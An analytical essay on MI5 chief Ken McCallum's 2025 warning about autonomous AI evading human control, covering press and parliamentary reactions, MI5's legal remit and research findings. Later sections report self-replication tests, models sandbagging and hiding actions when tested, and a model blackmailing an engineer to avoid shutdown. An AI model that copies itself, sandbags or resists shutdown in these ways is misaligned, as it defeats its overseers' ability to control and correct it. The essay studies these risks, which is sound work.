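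One explanation is that he had much else to cover. State threat investigations had risen by 48 per cent in a year, and MI5 and the police had dealt with twenty potentially lethal Iran-backed plots since January 2022. The war in Gaza had just passed its first anniversary, and *MI5 ‘alive’ to risk Middle East tensions pose to terror threat* (Thompson, 2024) took its headline from the possible effect of the Middle East on terrorism in Britain. McCallum also spoke to reporters that day and may have mentioned AI in those exchanges, which MI5's text does not include.

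Near the end of the 2024 speech, McCallum said that deciding how to use MI5's limited capacity was harder than he could remember, including how much to devote to immediate threats and how much to "next year's menaces". He did not name any of these future menaces in that passage, but in 2025 he named one, AI systems evading human control, and spoke of "the years ahead" rather than next year.

### The four statements compared

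The table leaves out McCallum's 2025 remarks on misuse and on MI5's own tools because only the part on autonomous AI was new.

| | Glasgow, June 2023 | Stanford, October 2023 | London, October 2024 | Autonomous AI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | MI5; foreign states seeking research | Terrorists, foreign states, others | MI5 | AI systems |
| Who is harmed | People a model misjudges (implied); universities | The public; technology companies | Nobody | "Us" |
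| Tense | Present | Present for theft, future for most misuse | Present | Future |
| Strength of claim | Plain statement | From "real concern" to "might" | Plain statement | "Potential", "may" |

In McCallum's speeches before 2025, someone was always using AI or trying to steal it. Even when he talked about an inaccurate model, an organisation had chosen to rely on it. The 2025 passage on autonomous AI is the first in these speeches to describe a system doing something that nobody wants.

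McCallum also tended to hedge more as he moved away from what MI5 could observe. He was blunt about the service's own software and about foreign states approaching academics, which his officers were seeing every week. He was more careful about what a terrorist might learn from a chatbot, and most careful about autonomous AI. This suggests that he hedged in 2025 because he had less evidence, and not just out of an official's habit, which would presumably have made him hedge about everything. The one exception is his 2025 claim about AI and elections, which he neither hedged nor supported.

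McCallum mentioned MI5's own use of AI on every occasion, each time with some form of the word "ethical". His phrase was "ethically, lawfully, intelligently" at Stanford, "lawfully and ethically" in 2024, and "ethically and responsibly" in 2025. He evidently thought the public would worry about what MI5 might do with AI, and he was still reassuring them in 2025, when he introduced a different worry.

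### Declining to predict

There was more continuity in how McCallum argued. At the 2023 summit he declined to predict that deepfakes would disrupt elections, but said that MI5 would be failing in its job if it did not think the possibility through. Two years later he declined to forecast Hollywood scenarios, and said that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. Set out in steps, the argument is the same:

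1. I am not predicting that this will happen.
2. It could happen, and it would be harmful.
3. An organisation with MI5's responsibilities would be at fault if it did not think about it.

He had also used part of this argument in his 2023 Glasgow lecture, but to support MI5's own use of AI. Where AI could improve MI5's judgements or productivity, he said, "we'd be negligent not to use it". He also warned against using AI "recklessly", by which he meant that MI5 might damage the democratic values it exists to protect. In 2025 he said it was reckless to ignore what AI might do.

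The head of a security service has good reason to like this argument. If he predicts an attack on an election and none comes, people will take his next warning less seriously, but if he says nothing and one does come, they will ask why he failed to see it. He avoids both problems by saying that MI5 is thinking about the possibility, though the drawback for his audience is that almost nothing could prove him wrong.

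MI5's interest in AI was easier to justify in 2023 than in 2025. Deepfakes already existed and were improving, several foreign states had obvious reasons to use them, and MI5's work already included protecting democracy from covert interference. Once McCallum had said that states could use deepfakes to interfere, it followed fairly directly that MI5 should think about it. In 2025, he was talking about autonomous AI systems that might not exist yet and might have no hostile person behind them. Somebody could accept that the danger was real and still think it was another organisation's job.

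In 2023 McCallum declined to predict whether his main worries about AI would come true. By 2025, according to MI5's text, he was describing the use of AI to manipulate elections as a fact, though he didn't say that the manipulation involved deepfakes. His other main worry from 2023, that AI would give people dangerous knowledge, was "not yet manifest" when he returned to it in October 2026. These two cases are no basis for forecasting whether autonomous AI will go from a possibility to a fact within a couple of years.

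### What his silence can show

MI5 may have begun to think about loss of control before 2025. McCallum's speeches contain only what he chose to tell a particular audience, and MI5 does most of its work in secret. In Glasgow, for instance, he said that MI5 had the previous year "made public" its collaboration on AI with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute. His wording implies that the two were already working together before the announcement.

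The reports of the 2025 speech also don't establish when the work started. The Independent reported that spies "have begun work", which doesn't indicate a start date. Loss of control was already part of the AI Safety Institute's remit when McCallum spoke in October 2024, so he may have thought that the institute should discuss the subject, or that MI5 had nothing useful to add.

The best reason not to read much into McCallum's silence on loss of control in his 2024 speech is that he also left out other AI topics he knew about. He didn't mention deepfakes, chatbot safeguards or the theft of AI research, all of which he had talked about in California a year earlier.

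## How the press and AI safety commentators read the passage

The main news reports on the speech covered China at length and AI very little. In September 2025 prosecutors had dropped charges that Christopher Cash and Christopher Berry gave China information that could harm British interests, and officials were still blaming one another for the collapse of the case. The Associated Press, in *MI5 chief says China is a security threat to UK* (2025), put the speech and the quarrel into one headline. McCallum also revealed that MI5 had acted against a Chinese threat within the past week. The Washington Times (2025) opened its summary of the Associated Press story with his description of China as a daily threat and the pressure over the failed prosecution, and then mentioned MI5's action.

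The BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* reported that McCallum had changed his speech to take account of the collapsed case and the attack on a Manchester synagogue two weeks earlier, in which two people died. It said he "seemed uncomfortable" when questions threatened to draw him into the political row. Its only sentence on AI, near the end, has him saying that the technology brings "immense benefits" but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential for harm. McCallum had said only "real benefits". The sentence doesn't mention autonomous systems, terrorists or hostile states, so readers could not tell what kind of harm he had in mind.

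CNN gave AI more space. Paton Walsh's last two paragraphs, about 15 per cent of his report, were about AI, a larger share than in the speech itself. The main Reuters story, *UK facing growing threat from Russia, Iran, and terrorists, MI5 chief says* (2025), led with states and terrorism, and Holden wrote a separate story about AI. The Press Association also ran a story entirely about AI.

The editors who led with something else made a reasonable choice. Two people had died in Manchester, ministers were in trouble over China, and McCallum had spent only about a minute on AI systems that might one day escape human control.

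### The reports that took up AI

The Press Association and CNN reported almost opposite halves of the passage. CNN reported that terrorists were already trying to use AI but not that it might escape human control, while the Press Association did the reverse. The agency's quotations, as printed by The Independent, begin with MI5's century of out-innovating its adversaries, which McCallum mentioned just after discussing terrorists, hostile states and MI5's own AI tools.

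The agency quoted the rest almost in full, so it kept all of McCallum's hedges. It added "out-of-control", which is fair shorthand for a system that evades control, and "rogue", which is less fair because it suggests a system that has turned against its owners, and McCallum had doubted whether AI could "mean" harm. The agency also used "rogue" in a sentence ending "the head of MI5 said", so a reader could easily have thought the word was McCallum's.

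The Independent called the danger a "potential risk" in its headline. The next day the Western Daily Press ran the same story under the headline *MI5 looking at risk from out-of-control AI* (2025), which omits "potential". The newspaper probably cut the word to save space, and the change matters little.

Holden was careful about autonomous AI. In his opening sentence, he wrote that systems acting without human control "could one day" pose a security threat, and he included McCallum's disclaimer about films. *UK Spy Chief Warns of AI Danger, Though Not Disaster-Movie Doom* (2025), a copy of his story in the trade publication Insurance Journal, also has the disclaimer in its headline. Holden attributed the "Terminator" comparison to unnamed "tech leaders", not to McCallum. The comparison still made readers think of killer robots, even though Holden was reporting that McCallum wasn't predicting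 them.

Holden kept McCallum's hedges about the possible future risk of AI evading human control, but he was less careful about misuse, which McCallum said was already happening. McCallum had said that would-be terrorists "try to harness" AI for propaganda, weapons research and target reconnaissance. Holden called them terrorists, wrote that they "employed" AI, and left out the weapons research.

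CNN cut the passage in a way that left the Hollywood disclaimer referring to the terrorists. The only trace of autonomous AI is Paton Walsh's introductory phrase about AI's role in "future and present threats". He also reported that McCallum saw real benefits "in threat detection", although McCallum was talking about AI in general. An attentive reader might have suspected that something was missing, because it would be strange to say that AI may never mean us harm if the only worry were terrorists using chatbots, who do intend harm.

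The trade association techUK paraphrased the passage for technology companies and made several errors. In *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update*, techUK wrote that MI5 had seen a "significant rise" in states' exploitation of AI, including to spread propaganda "across Western nations". McCallum had not described a trend, and he had associated propaganda with terrorists. techUK left out his accusation that states were manipulating elections. On autonomous AI, it wrote that MI5 and its partners were "becoming increasingly aware of the future risks". This keeps "future" but drops "potential" and any mention of evading control, so a company reading it would not know what the risks were. "Increasingly aware" also suggests that MI5 had already been learning about the risks, whereas McCallum said that it needed to start by learning the size of the problem.

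Proto Thema (2025), a Greek news site, published an English version that seems to have been translated into Greek and back. The site wrote in its headline that AI "can escape" human oversight and control, but kept "may escape" in the quotation below. It also changed MI5's need to "scope out" the next frontier into a need to "overcome" it, which is a much larger task.

| Report | McCallum's words on autonomous AI | Writer's own words | Hedges |
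|---|---|---|---|
| Press Association, in The Independent | Nearly all | "Rogue", "out-of-control", "tackling" | Kept |
| Reuters, by Holden | Most | "Terminator", "doom scenarios" | Kept |
| CNN, by Paton Walsh | The lines on Hollywood and on meaning harm | "Future and present threats" | "May evade" cut with its sentence |
| BBC | "Reckless to ignore" | "Immense" | Autonomous AI not mentioned |
| techUK | "Non-human, autonomous AI systems" | "Increasingly aware" | Only "future" kept |
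| Proto Thema | The main sentence, retranslated | "Can escape", "overcome" | Kept in the text, lost in the headline |

Writers who paraphrased McCallum generally lost the hedges that direct quotations kept. Holden's opening sentence is the exception. Reporters have little reason to remove a "may" on purpose, but a paraphrase has to be shorter than the original, and a hedge is the easiest thing to cut while keeping the sentence grammatical.

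### Ministers' answers

Six days after the speech, a member of the House of Lords asked the Home Office what it thought of McCallum's remarks and what it was doing about threats from autonomous AI. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, replied on 5 November. In his answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said McCallum had noted that AI's "misuse or loss of control poses serious risks".

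The minister's version used the terms "loss of control" and "serious", which McCallum had not, and turned his "potential future risks" into risks that exist now. The gist was still recognisable, but the department that oversees MI5 had made the warning stronger than MI5 had, and people could now quote a minister for a version without McCallum's hedges.

Hanson did not say what the Home Office thought of the remarks. He described relevant work with the intelligence agencies and the AI Security Institute, which he called by its old name, on assessing threats and making AI systems follow their operators' intentions. He ended by citing American investment in British AI infrastructure, which does not obviously protect against a system that evades control.

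In December an MP used McCallum's phrase, without naming him, in a question to the Technology Secretary about the "potential merits" of mitigating "potential future risks". Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, answered that models behaving in unintended ways "could lead to" a loss of control, and that many experts took the possibility seriously. His answer was about as cautious as McCallum's speech and relied on the experts rather than on MI5. He also cited a fund of up to £15 million for research on making AI systems reliably follow human values.

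### Peers and ControlAI

The fullest discussion of the passage came on 8 January 2026, when Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, made it the basis of a short debate in the House of Lords. ControlAI, an AI safety nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI that could outdo people at every mental task), had helped Fairfax prepare his speech. He thanked it at the start, according to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record. Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, also mentioned helpful briefings from its advisers. It is not clear from their thanks whether ControlAI suggested quoting McCallum, or what it thought he had shown.

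Fairfax's written question quoted the warning accurately, including "potential future risks". When he quoted it aloud, he left out "potential future" and "autonomous". He then cited a statement by AI scientists and company heads about the risk of human extinction, and asked the government to recognise that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. He recommended the film "Ex Machina" to show why people might not be able to switch off an AI system.

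McCallum did not mention superintelligence or extinction, and he declined to forecast film plots. A system can evade people without being cleverer than they are, and what happens next depends on what it is doing and what it can access. The passage therefore supports Fairfax's view that loss of control deserves attention, but not his view of the outcome. Fairfax had other evidence, such as an estimate by the head of the AI company Anthropic that AI has a 10 to 25 per cent chance of destroying humanity. He could have made his case for a ban without McCallum's warning, because it depends on claims like the Anthropic estimate.

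Other speakers mentioned the passage more briefly. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, cited fears that the technology could get out of control, "expressed by the head of MI5 no less". She wanted an inquiry like the philosopher Mary Warnock's in the 1980s, which settled what scientists should be allowed to do with human embryos. Viscount Camrose, for the Conservative front bench, took McCallum's warning and others like it as a reminder that AI was moving "far faster than anyone has expected". McCallum had said that capabilities were powering ahead, but he had not described the pace as unexpected.

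Baroness Foster, a former First Minister of Northern Ireland, came closest to McCallum's reasoning. She distinguished intentional harm from unintentional or reckless harm, which she thought would be harder to detect and regulate. McCallum made much the same distinction in his line about AI never meaning us harm. But she then applied his phrase "reckless to ignore" to superintelligence, which he had not discussed.

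Harding's "no less" points to much of the passage's appeal to campaigners, which is that the speaker was the head of MI5. Warnings from AI researchers were familiar by then, and a sceptical minister could put them down to professional enthusiasm or science fiction. The head of MI5 is much harder to dismiss. But his expertise is in spies and terrorists, and he had told his Glasgow audience in 2023 that others could speak about AI with more authority. His warning strongly suggests that a serious institution thought the subject worth its time, but it is weak evidence about what AI systems will do, unless MI5 knew something he did not mention.

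The House of Lords Library's briefing gave peers nearly the whole passage, including the disclaimer about Hollywood, and Camrose praised the briefing in his speech. Only the minister, Lord Leong, mentioned the disclaimer. He said that the warning was about responsibility and not about "panic or science fiction scenarios", though "responsibility" was his own interpretation. He later said that the true danger was "failing to think enough", which is very nearly McCallum's argument.

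On 22 January Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords that McCallum had warned about "AI's ability to implement harm", particularly from autonomous systems "that are free of human oversight" (Hansard, 2026). This was stronger than McCallum's own wording, which referred to "potential" harm and systems that "may evade" oversight. Russell then turned immediately to a cyber espionage campaign, detected by Anthropic, in which spies used AI agents. That was misuse, which McCallum had kept separate from autonomous AI. Still, Russell ended with a good question about what mechanisms the government was setting up to keep meaningful human control. Leong, less attentive than two weeks earlier, talked about the moon landing, Henry Ford and £500 million for British AI, but named no mechanism.

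On 26 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, quoted McCallum and kept all of his hedges (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). He also cited the AI Security Institute's warning about a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in a worst case, and urged ministers to talk to other countries about safety controls. In reply, the minister discussed the institute's research but did not mention MI5 (Westminster Brief). Three days later, Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026).

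Hunt was careful, but the two warnings he quoted may not be independent. McCallum did not say where MI5's concern came from, but he had named the institute as one of the bodies thinking about the problem, and it has far more technical knowledge of AI than MI5 does. If MI5 got its concern from the institute, Hunt was in effect quoting the institute twice.

### Hype, present harms and money

Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, said in the January debate that she began "from a position of some scepticism". She said there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI, and that a growing number of experts doubted whether language models would ever reach that level without some kind of physical body.

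This is a reasonable doubt about superintelligence and therefore about much of what Fairfax said. It applies less to McCallum's warning, because he made no claim about human-level AI. An agent that can copy itself and hide the copies would be a problem even if it fell short of human ability at other tasks.

Bennett was more worried about resilience. A few days earlier, 45,000 households, four hospitals and 74 care homes in Berlin had lost electricity, and many did not get it back until the middle of the week. She pointed out that a British trial of AI for predicting floods would depend on power and data that could fail in the same way. She was worried that a power cut would stop AI systems people relied on, which is nearly the reverse of the problem McCallum was considering, that people might not be able to stop an AI system.

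Some speakers focused on harm that had already happened. Foster talked about unregulated AI toys and about young people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to chatbots. She did not call loss of control a distraction from these cases, but others could, since ministers have limited time. McCallum had partly answered that objection by saying that MI5 must look ahead "while contending with today's threats", but he meant terrorists and hostile states. Chatbots that harm young people are mostly a matter for other parts of government, and he did not say in the passage whether they should come first.

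Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, objected that AI would evade control not "because it suddenly becomes clever" but because people had designed systems in which nobody was responsible, could see clearly or could intervene in time. McCallum's wording does not rule out this passive route to loss of control. Kidron was also concerned that Britain was coming to depend on American companies whose systems it could not inspect or leave.

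Kidron was probably right that bad design would make any loss of control more likely, but she was too confident in ruling out the alternative. In the same debate, Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, cited an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to shut it down. The experiment was artificial, but the model's behaviour is hard to describe as a failure of supervision alone.

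No speaker in the debate accused McCallum himself of hype or suggested that he wanted a bigger budget. This is weak evidence, because the peers who attend a debate on controlling AI are mostly those who already worry about it. McCallum did not ask for money, so a critic who suspected that motive would find little in the text to quote.

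## Why a counter-intelligence service raised loss of control

In MI5's published version of the speech, the one reason McCallum gave for thinking about autonomous AI now was that AI capabilities "continue to power ahead". That might explain why somebody in government should be thinking about it, but not why MI5 should, since its officers deal with terrorists, spies and the people they hire.

This is the only reason McCallum himself gave. Every other explanation is an inference about his motives, though several start from solid facts. Parliament defined MI5's job broadly in 1989. McCallum had already described how the service weighs unlikely disasters, and British governments had been endorsing statements about loss of control for two years. Researchers had begun to test for it, and MI5, like any public body, has its own interests.

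### The remit in the 1989 Act

Parliament first defined MI5's work in the Security Service Act 1989, eighty years after the service was founded. Under section 1, MI5's function is to protect national security "and, in particular," to protect it against spying, terrorism, sabotage, people working for foreign powers, and attempts to overthrow or weaken parliamentary democracy. MI5 must also safeguard the country's economic well-being against threats from "the actions or intentions of persons" abroad.

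The Security Service Act 1989 does not name AI systems that escape human control in its list of threats, so MI5's claim to the subject rests on the words "in particular", which introduce the list. MPs debated the wording for hours in January 1989 (Hansard, 1989). Richard Shepherd, a Conservative, wanted a closed definition of threats to national security. Robert Maclennan, an opposition MP, asked whether "in particular" would make MI5's scope too wide.

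Douglas Hurd, the Home Secretary, replied that the government had left the list open on purpose, because nobody can always foresee "from where the next threat will come". If somebody secretly developed a devastating new weapon, he said, a closed list would stop MI5 from acting unless the case involved terrorism, sabotage or foreign agents. He added that a list written thirty years earlier might not have stressed terrorism. The following week, in the debate recorded in Hansard's *Security Service Bill*, he said that MI5 should be able to make "any contribution" to the nation's security that was "clearly necessary".

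Hurd's argument about the secret weapon applies nearly as well to an AI system that nobody can stop. One difference is that people build weapons in order to threaten someone. The argument also includes the condition "clearly necessary", and in October 2025 it was not clear that loss of control would ever happen, let alone that MI5 would have anything to contribute.

MI5 reads the Act much as Hurd did. Its web page *Law and Governance* says that the Act gives "some examples" of the threats MI5 must counter. The page's summary of the Act leaves out "in particular", so anyone who reads only the summary will think the list is complete. MI5 also says publicly that it is concerned about the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which section 1 does not mention. That is a partial precedent for working on an unlisted danger, although the people seeking these weapons often work for foreign states,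 which the Act does cover.

Every threat that the Act names has people behind it. The clause on parliamentary democracy requires them to intend the damage, and Hurd told MPs it would not be enough for someone's actions to have "that unintended effect". An AI system that wrecked an election while trying to speed up the count would not meet his test for subversion. The clause on economic well-being is slightly broader. It covers actions or intentions, and Hurd said it would cover "adverse developments" abroad as well as hostile acts. Because English law counts a company as a person, an American company that released a dangerous AI system might come within that clause, though the system itself would not.

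The MPs who disliked the Act's open wording were worried about civil liberties. They had heard that MI5 tapped the telephones of trade union leaders and peace campaigners, and they did not want "national security" to mean whatever a Home Secretary believed it meant. Thinking about AI does not require MI5 to intercept anyone's communications. The wording would matter much more than it did in October 2025 if MI5 wanted to read the messages of engineers at an AI company for signs that they had lost control of a system. It would then need a warrant, which first the Home Secretary and then a judicial commissioner would have to approve as necessary and proportionate.

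The law therefore allows MI5 to look at the subject but does not itself give it a reason to. Nothing in the speech suggests that McCallum had the wording of the Act in mind.

### Threats without intent

British officials judge the threat from terrorism partly on what they know of "terrorist intentions and capabilities", according to the UK Government's *Threat Levels*. ProtectUK, a police counter-terrorism website, also lists timescale and the available intelligence as factors.

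Researchers can test an autonomous AI system's capability, at least roughly, but they disagree about timescale. There is hardly any intelligence of the usual kind to gather, because there is no conspiracy for an informant to join. Intention is the hardest factor to assess, which may be why McCallum kept the word "threat" for human adversaries and spoke of "risks" from AI.

A thin sense of "intention" would be enough for some purposes. A chess player predicts a chess program's moves by assuming that it is trying to win, without believing that it wants anything. An investigator could similarly ask what a runaway agent is trying to achieve, what it needs for that and where it will probably go next. MI5's officers routinely ask these questions about people. Intention in this sense gives nobody a reason to blame the agent, but assuming it would help investigators find the agent. The assumption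 may fail if the agent has no stable goal.

So a system without feelings or malice can still be a threat to people. But officers assessing that threat would lack important information. They may know a terrorist group's intentions better than anything else about it, because they have read its members' messages. With an AI system, they would have to infer the goal from its behaviour, or from written reasoning that might not reflect what was driving it.

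Protective security largely avoids the problem, because good defences work whatever the attacker's motive. McCallum told his Glasgow audience in 2023 that reducing the country's vulnerability was MI5's "second, less famous role", and that trying to take on every attacker individually was a poor strategy. For decades the predecessor of the National Protective Security Authority mainly advised the operators of critical infrastructure, which is among the places where a runaway AI system could do most harm. The Centre for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has recommended keeping autonomous AI out of energy, water and health systems altogether, according to the House of Lords Library.

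MI5's experience of disloyal employees may be more useful still. In a study subtitled *How LLMs could be insider threats*, Lynch and colleagues described large language models (LLMs) blackmailing officials at an imaginary company. An organisation worried about insiders limits what each employee can access, keeps records that employees can't alter and requires a second person to approve anything dangerous. It applies these precautions to everyone, without first working out who is disloyal. The same precautions would restrain an AI agent whether or not it has intentions. They would need some adapting, because an AI agent, unlike an employee, could copy itself.

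This is perhaps the best answer to what MI5 could add, but McCallum did not give it. He recommended the protective security advice to businesses just before he turned to AI, without connecting the two. The order of his remarks is only weak evidence that he had the connection in mind.

### Missed threats and false alarms

McCallum explained in Glasgow how MI5 compares two kinds of mistake. With a false positive, officers pursue a threat that turns out not to be real, which takes time away from real threats and may intrude on an innocent person's privacy. With a false negative, they miss a real threat. In the text that MI5 published, he called false negatives "even worse". He was talking about risks that are often unlikely but horrifying, so one miss can do far more harm than many wasted weeks.

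False alarms can also take up years of investigators' time. From 1964 to 1971, investigators looked into an allegation that either Sir Roger Hollis, a former Director General of MI5, or his deputy had been a Soviet agent, but they reached no firm conclusion. MI5 now says publicly that an internal review in 1988 found the case so insubstantial that nobody should have pursued it.

Loss of control seems to be the sort of risk McCallum described in Glasgow, and "reckless to ignore" suggests that he worries more about missing something than about wasting time. But this explanation is also an inference, and it stretches his Glasgow remarks, which were about leads, or pieces of information about particular people. Even with leads, the fear of missing something does not settle what to do, because MI5 has too few officers to follow them all and turns some away every day. Officers also judge a lead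 partly by their experience of how common that kind of threat is, and nobody has such experience of AI systems escaping control.

A worked example shows how far the reasoning can go without it. **Every number in the example is invented.** Suppose that preparing for a serious loss of control costs £20 million, that the event would do £10 billion of harm, and that preparation would avert 20 per cent of the harm, or £2 billion. On average, preparing pays if the probability of the event, multiplied by £2 billion, comes to more than £20 million:

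probability > cost ÷ (harm × share averted)

£20 million ÷ (£10 billion × 0.2) = 0.01, or 1 per cent

Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent should therefore prepare, even though they are 98 per cent sure the preparation will prove unnecessary. Whether preparing is worthwhile depends heavily on the share of the harm it would prevent.

| Share of harm averted | Harm averted if the event happens | Preparing pays if the probability is above |
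|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | £5 billion | 0.4 per cent |
| 20 per cent | £2 billion | 1 per cent |
| 2 per cent | £200 million | 10 per cent |
| 0.2 per cent | £20 million | Never |

In the bottom row, preparing only breaks even if the disaster is certain. Debates about AI risk are usually about how likely the disaster is and how bad it would be. Two people could agree on both and still disagree about whether to prepare, because one of them thinks nothing useful can be done yet.

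The £20 million probably understates the cost. MI5 would be paying its officers anyway, so the real cost of moving them to AI is the value of the harm they would have prevented in their old jobs. If that is £100 million, the probability above which preparation is worthwhile rises from 1 per cent to 5 per cent in the example. A larger estimate of the harm from AI can distort the answer in the other direction. If that harm were a thousand times larger, at £10 trillion, and the cost were still £20 million, preparation would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.001 per cent. Anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any precaution this way, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the calculation when the harm is a guess.

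MI5 could also wait. Suppose the chance of the event over ten years is 5 per cent, made up of 1 per cent in the first three years and 4 per cent after that. Preparing now would avert an average of £100 million of harm and cost £20 million, a net gain of £80 million. But suppose that in three years MI5 could prepare twice as well for the same money, because people would then know what the dangerous systems looked like. It would have no protection in the first three years, but it would avert 40 per cent of the harm after that. Waiting would therefore avert an average of £160 million of harm, a net gain of £140 million, so it would be the better choice.

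Waiting is better only if someone uses the three years to learn. A £1 million study would add £80 million of benefit if later preparation without it would be no better than today's. McCallum said MI5 needed to "scope out" the problem, and this is roughly the case for doing so. Preparing at once would be better, however, if 3 of the 5 percentage points fell within the first three years.

It is doubtful that MI5 could have averted much by preparing in 2025, because most of the proposed remedies were for others to carry out. RAND wanted AI developers to have plans for escalating an incident and containing it quickly, and wanted governments to consider compulsory reporting and to protect whistleblowers. The Centre for AI Safety suggested internationally agreed off switches and legal liability for cloud computing companies whose machines run an escaped system. MI5 could advise on some of these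 measures but could not carry out any of them alone. The example therefore supports a small study much better than a large programme.

### What the government had already said

The British government had publicly discussed loss of control of AI since 2023. On 26 October that year, nine days after McCallum's appearance at Stanford, it published three papers for the upcoming AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), announced a report "drawing on sources including intelligence assessments". That phrase alone does not establish that the intelligence agencies were already warning about loss of control.

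The details of the release do not support that. It credits intelligence assessments for only one of the three papers, the one on the risks of generative AI up to 2025. The risks it mentions from that paper, stronger "threat actors" and more effective attacks, are forms of misuse. It mentions loss of control when describing another paper, the UK Government's *Frontier AI*, which covers the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. *Frontier AI* states that it represents neither government policy nor the views of its reviewers, who included Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI. The third paper, the UK Government's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), also states that it is not government policy.

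The intelligence agencies' publicly acknowledged contribution concerned people misusing AI. They may have contributed more, since the release also describes the three papers as a single report that draws on intelligence. But that description doesn't prove that MI5 had a view on loss of control in 2023.

At the summit a week later, delegates held a separate roundtable on loss of control, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The countries attending also signed the Bletchley Declaration. The House of Lords Library quotes its warning that substantial risks "may arise" from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". McCallum's position two years later was close to this and similarly tentative. The signatories also gave a reason he left out, which is that people do not fully understand these systems' capabilities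 and so find them hard to predict.

The Conservative government then set up a Central AI Risk Function in the technology department to work with the AI Safety Institute on risks including loss of control. In February 2024 the government told regulators that it was "vital to be able to intervene" in an AI system's operations, however safe or autonomous the system was. Labour kept the institute when it came to power that July. McCallum was therefore not taking sides between the parties when he raised the risk, which an apolitical service has to be careful about.

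The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Bengio led for the 30 countries represented at the summit, describes experts who agreed that existing AI systems could not undermine human control but disagreed about future ones. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but worth attention because it would be so serious. The likelihood depends on how quickly AI systems develop the necessary abilities and on whether they would use them, so someone who is sure the abilities are coming can still expect well-trained systems never to use them.

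McCallum's position was closest to the last of these, though he didn't say how likely loss of control was. He could take this position without contradicting ministers or going further than the scientists had, which must have made the passage easier to write. It is an inference that he took it from these documents. They also don't explain why he raised the issue when he did, because the Bletchley Declaration was already nearly a year old when he gave his October 2024 speech, which didn't mention loss of control.

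### The test evidence by October 2025

In April 2025 the AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves without human help. To do this, an agent would have to obtain money or computing power, get a copy of its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), start the copy running on another machine and keep it running. The institute gave leading models separate tasks from each of these stages in controlled conditions.

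The models did well on many of the tasks, such as renting computers from a cloud provider and copying weights out of a weakly protected system. They struggled with identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves in the real world, but were improving quickly.

RepliBench measured ability. In September 2025, a month before McCallum's speech, the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and the AI company OpenAI published a study that came closer to measuring willingness. They looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately hides something relevant from the people it works for. In one kind of test, a model found a document suggesting that it would not be released if it scored too well. Some models then gave wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The researchers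 also trained two OpenAI models to consider a set of rules against deception before acting, and tested them in situations unlike those used in training.

Covert actions became much rarer after the training but did not disappear. The models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so it was hard to know how much of the improvement would last outside tests. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the models then in public use could suddenly begin scheming in seriously harmful ways.

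Officials assess both the capability and the intent of terrorists, and the two studies together roughly cover the same two questions for AI models. The findings do not establish a threat, however. Copying a file when told to does not show an inclination to escape, and hiding a fact in a contrived office scenario does not show that a model could keep running outside the company's computers.

Tests can overstate or understate a model's ability to escape human control. The RepliBench tasks were simpler than a real escape, in which an agent would have to complete every stage in turn while engineers tried to stop it, and one failure might expose the whole attempt. But researchers may not have found the best way to bring out a model's abilities, and a model that deliberately underperforms will seem weaker than it is. Behaviour in a test is also poor evidence of behaviour in use if the model can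 tell the difference. The results still have value, but these problems make it impossible to turn a score into a probability of escape, which a comparison of costs and benefits needs.

This is the best explanation of why McCallum raised the subject in 2025 rather than 2024, but it too is an inference, because he cited no test. He did praise the AI Security Institute, which had run RepliBench, and he may also have seen unpublished results.

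### Money, relevance and recruits

A cynic would say that MI5 raised loss of control to get money, and it did have reason to want more. In a recorded interview that the Times obtained in 2024, McCallum said that growing aggression by states had forced MI5 to make "uncomfortable choices" with its "finite" resources and to pare back its work on terrorism. *MI5 forced to ‘pare back’ counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (MCAC, 2024), a copy of a press report on an American state government website, describes the interview.

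The AI passage does not look like a bid for funds. It lasted about a minute and contained no request. Earlier in the speech, McCallum said he hoped other professionals would help vulnerable young people so that "expensive and scarce MI5 capabilities are not needed", whereas someone trying to enlarge a service would not usually want to hand its work to others.

McCallum may have wanted more funding even though he didn't ask for it. A Director General can discuss his budget in private and use a public speech just to get people used to the idea that MI5 deals with AI. But a shortage of money is also a reason to stay out of AI, because a service that has already cut its counter-terrorism work gives up other useful work for every officer it moves to a new subject.

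A wish to stay relevant is a more plausible motive. The government had added "Security" to the name of its AI institute eight months earlier, and MI5 might have looked old-fashioned if it had nothing to say about autonomous systems. McCallum named MI5 first among the organisations that should be thinking about them. But he was speaking at MI5, which may explain the order, and his one compliment went to the institute, which would be odd if he saw it as a rival.

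McCallum might also have hoped to attract technical recruits, but in October 2025 he only praised his existing staff and did not invite anyone to join them. In Glasgow, by contrast, he made what he called "a direct appeal" for applicants and told the audience to visit MI5's website because "It might change your life." The October speech may have made MI5 more interesting to young machine learning engineers, but there can't have been many in the audience of invited guests and security correspondents.

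MI5 may therefore have raised loss of control out of institutional interest, though very little in the text supports this. Such a motive would not make the warning wrong, since an agency can benefit when people take a real danger seriously.

### The Australian comparison

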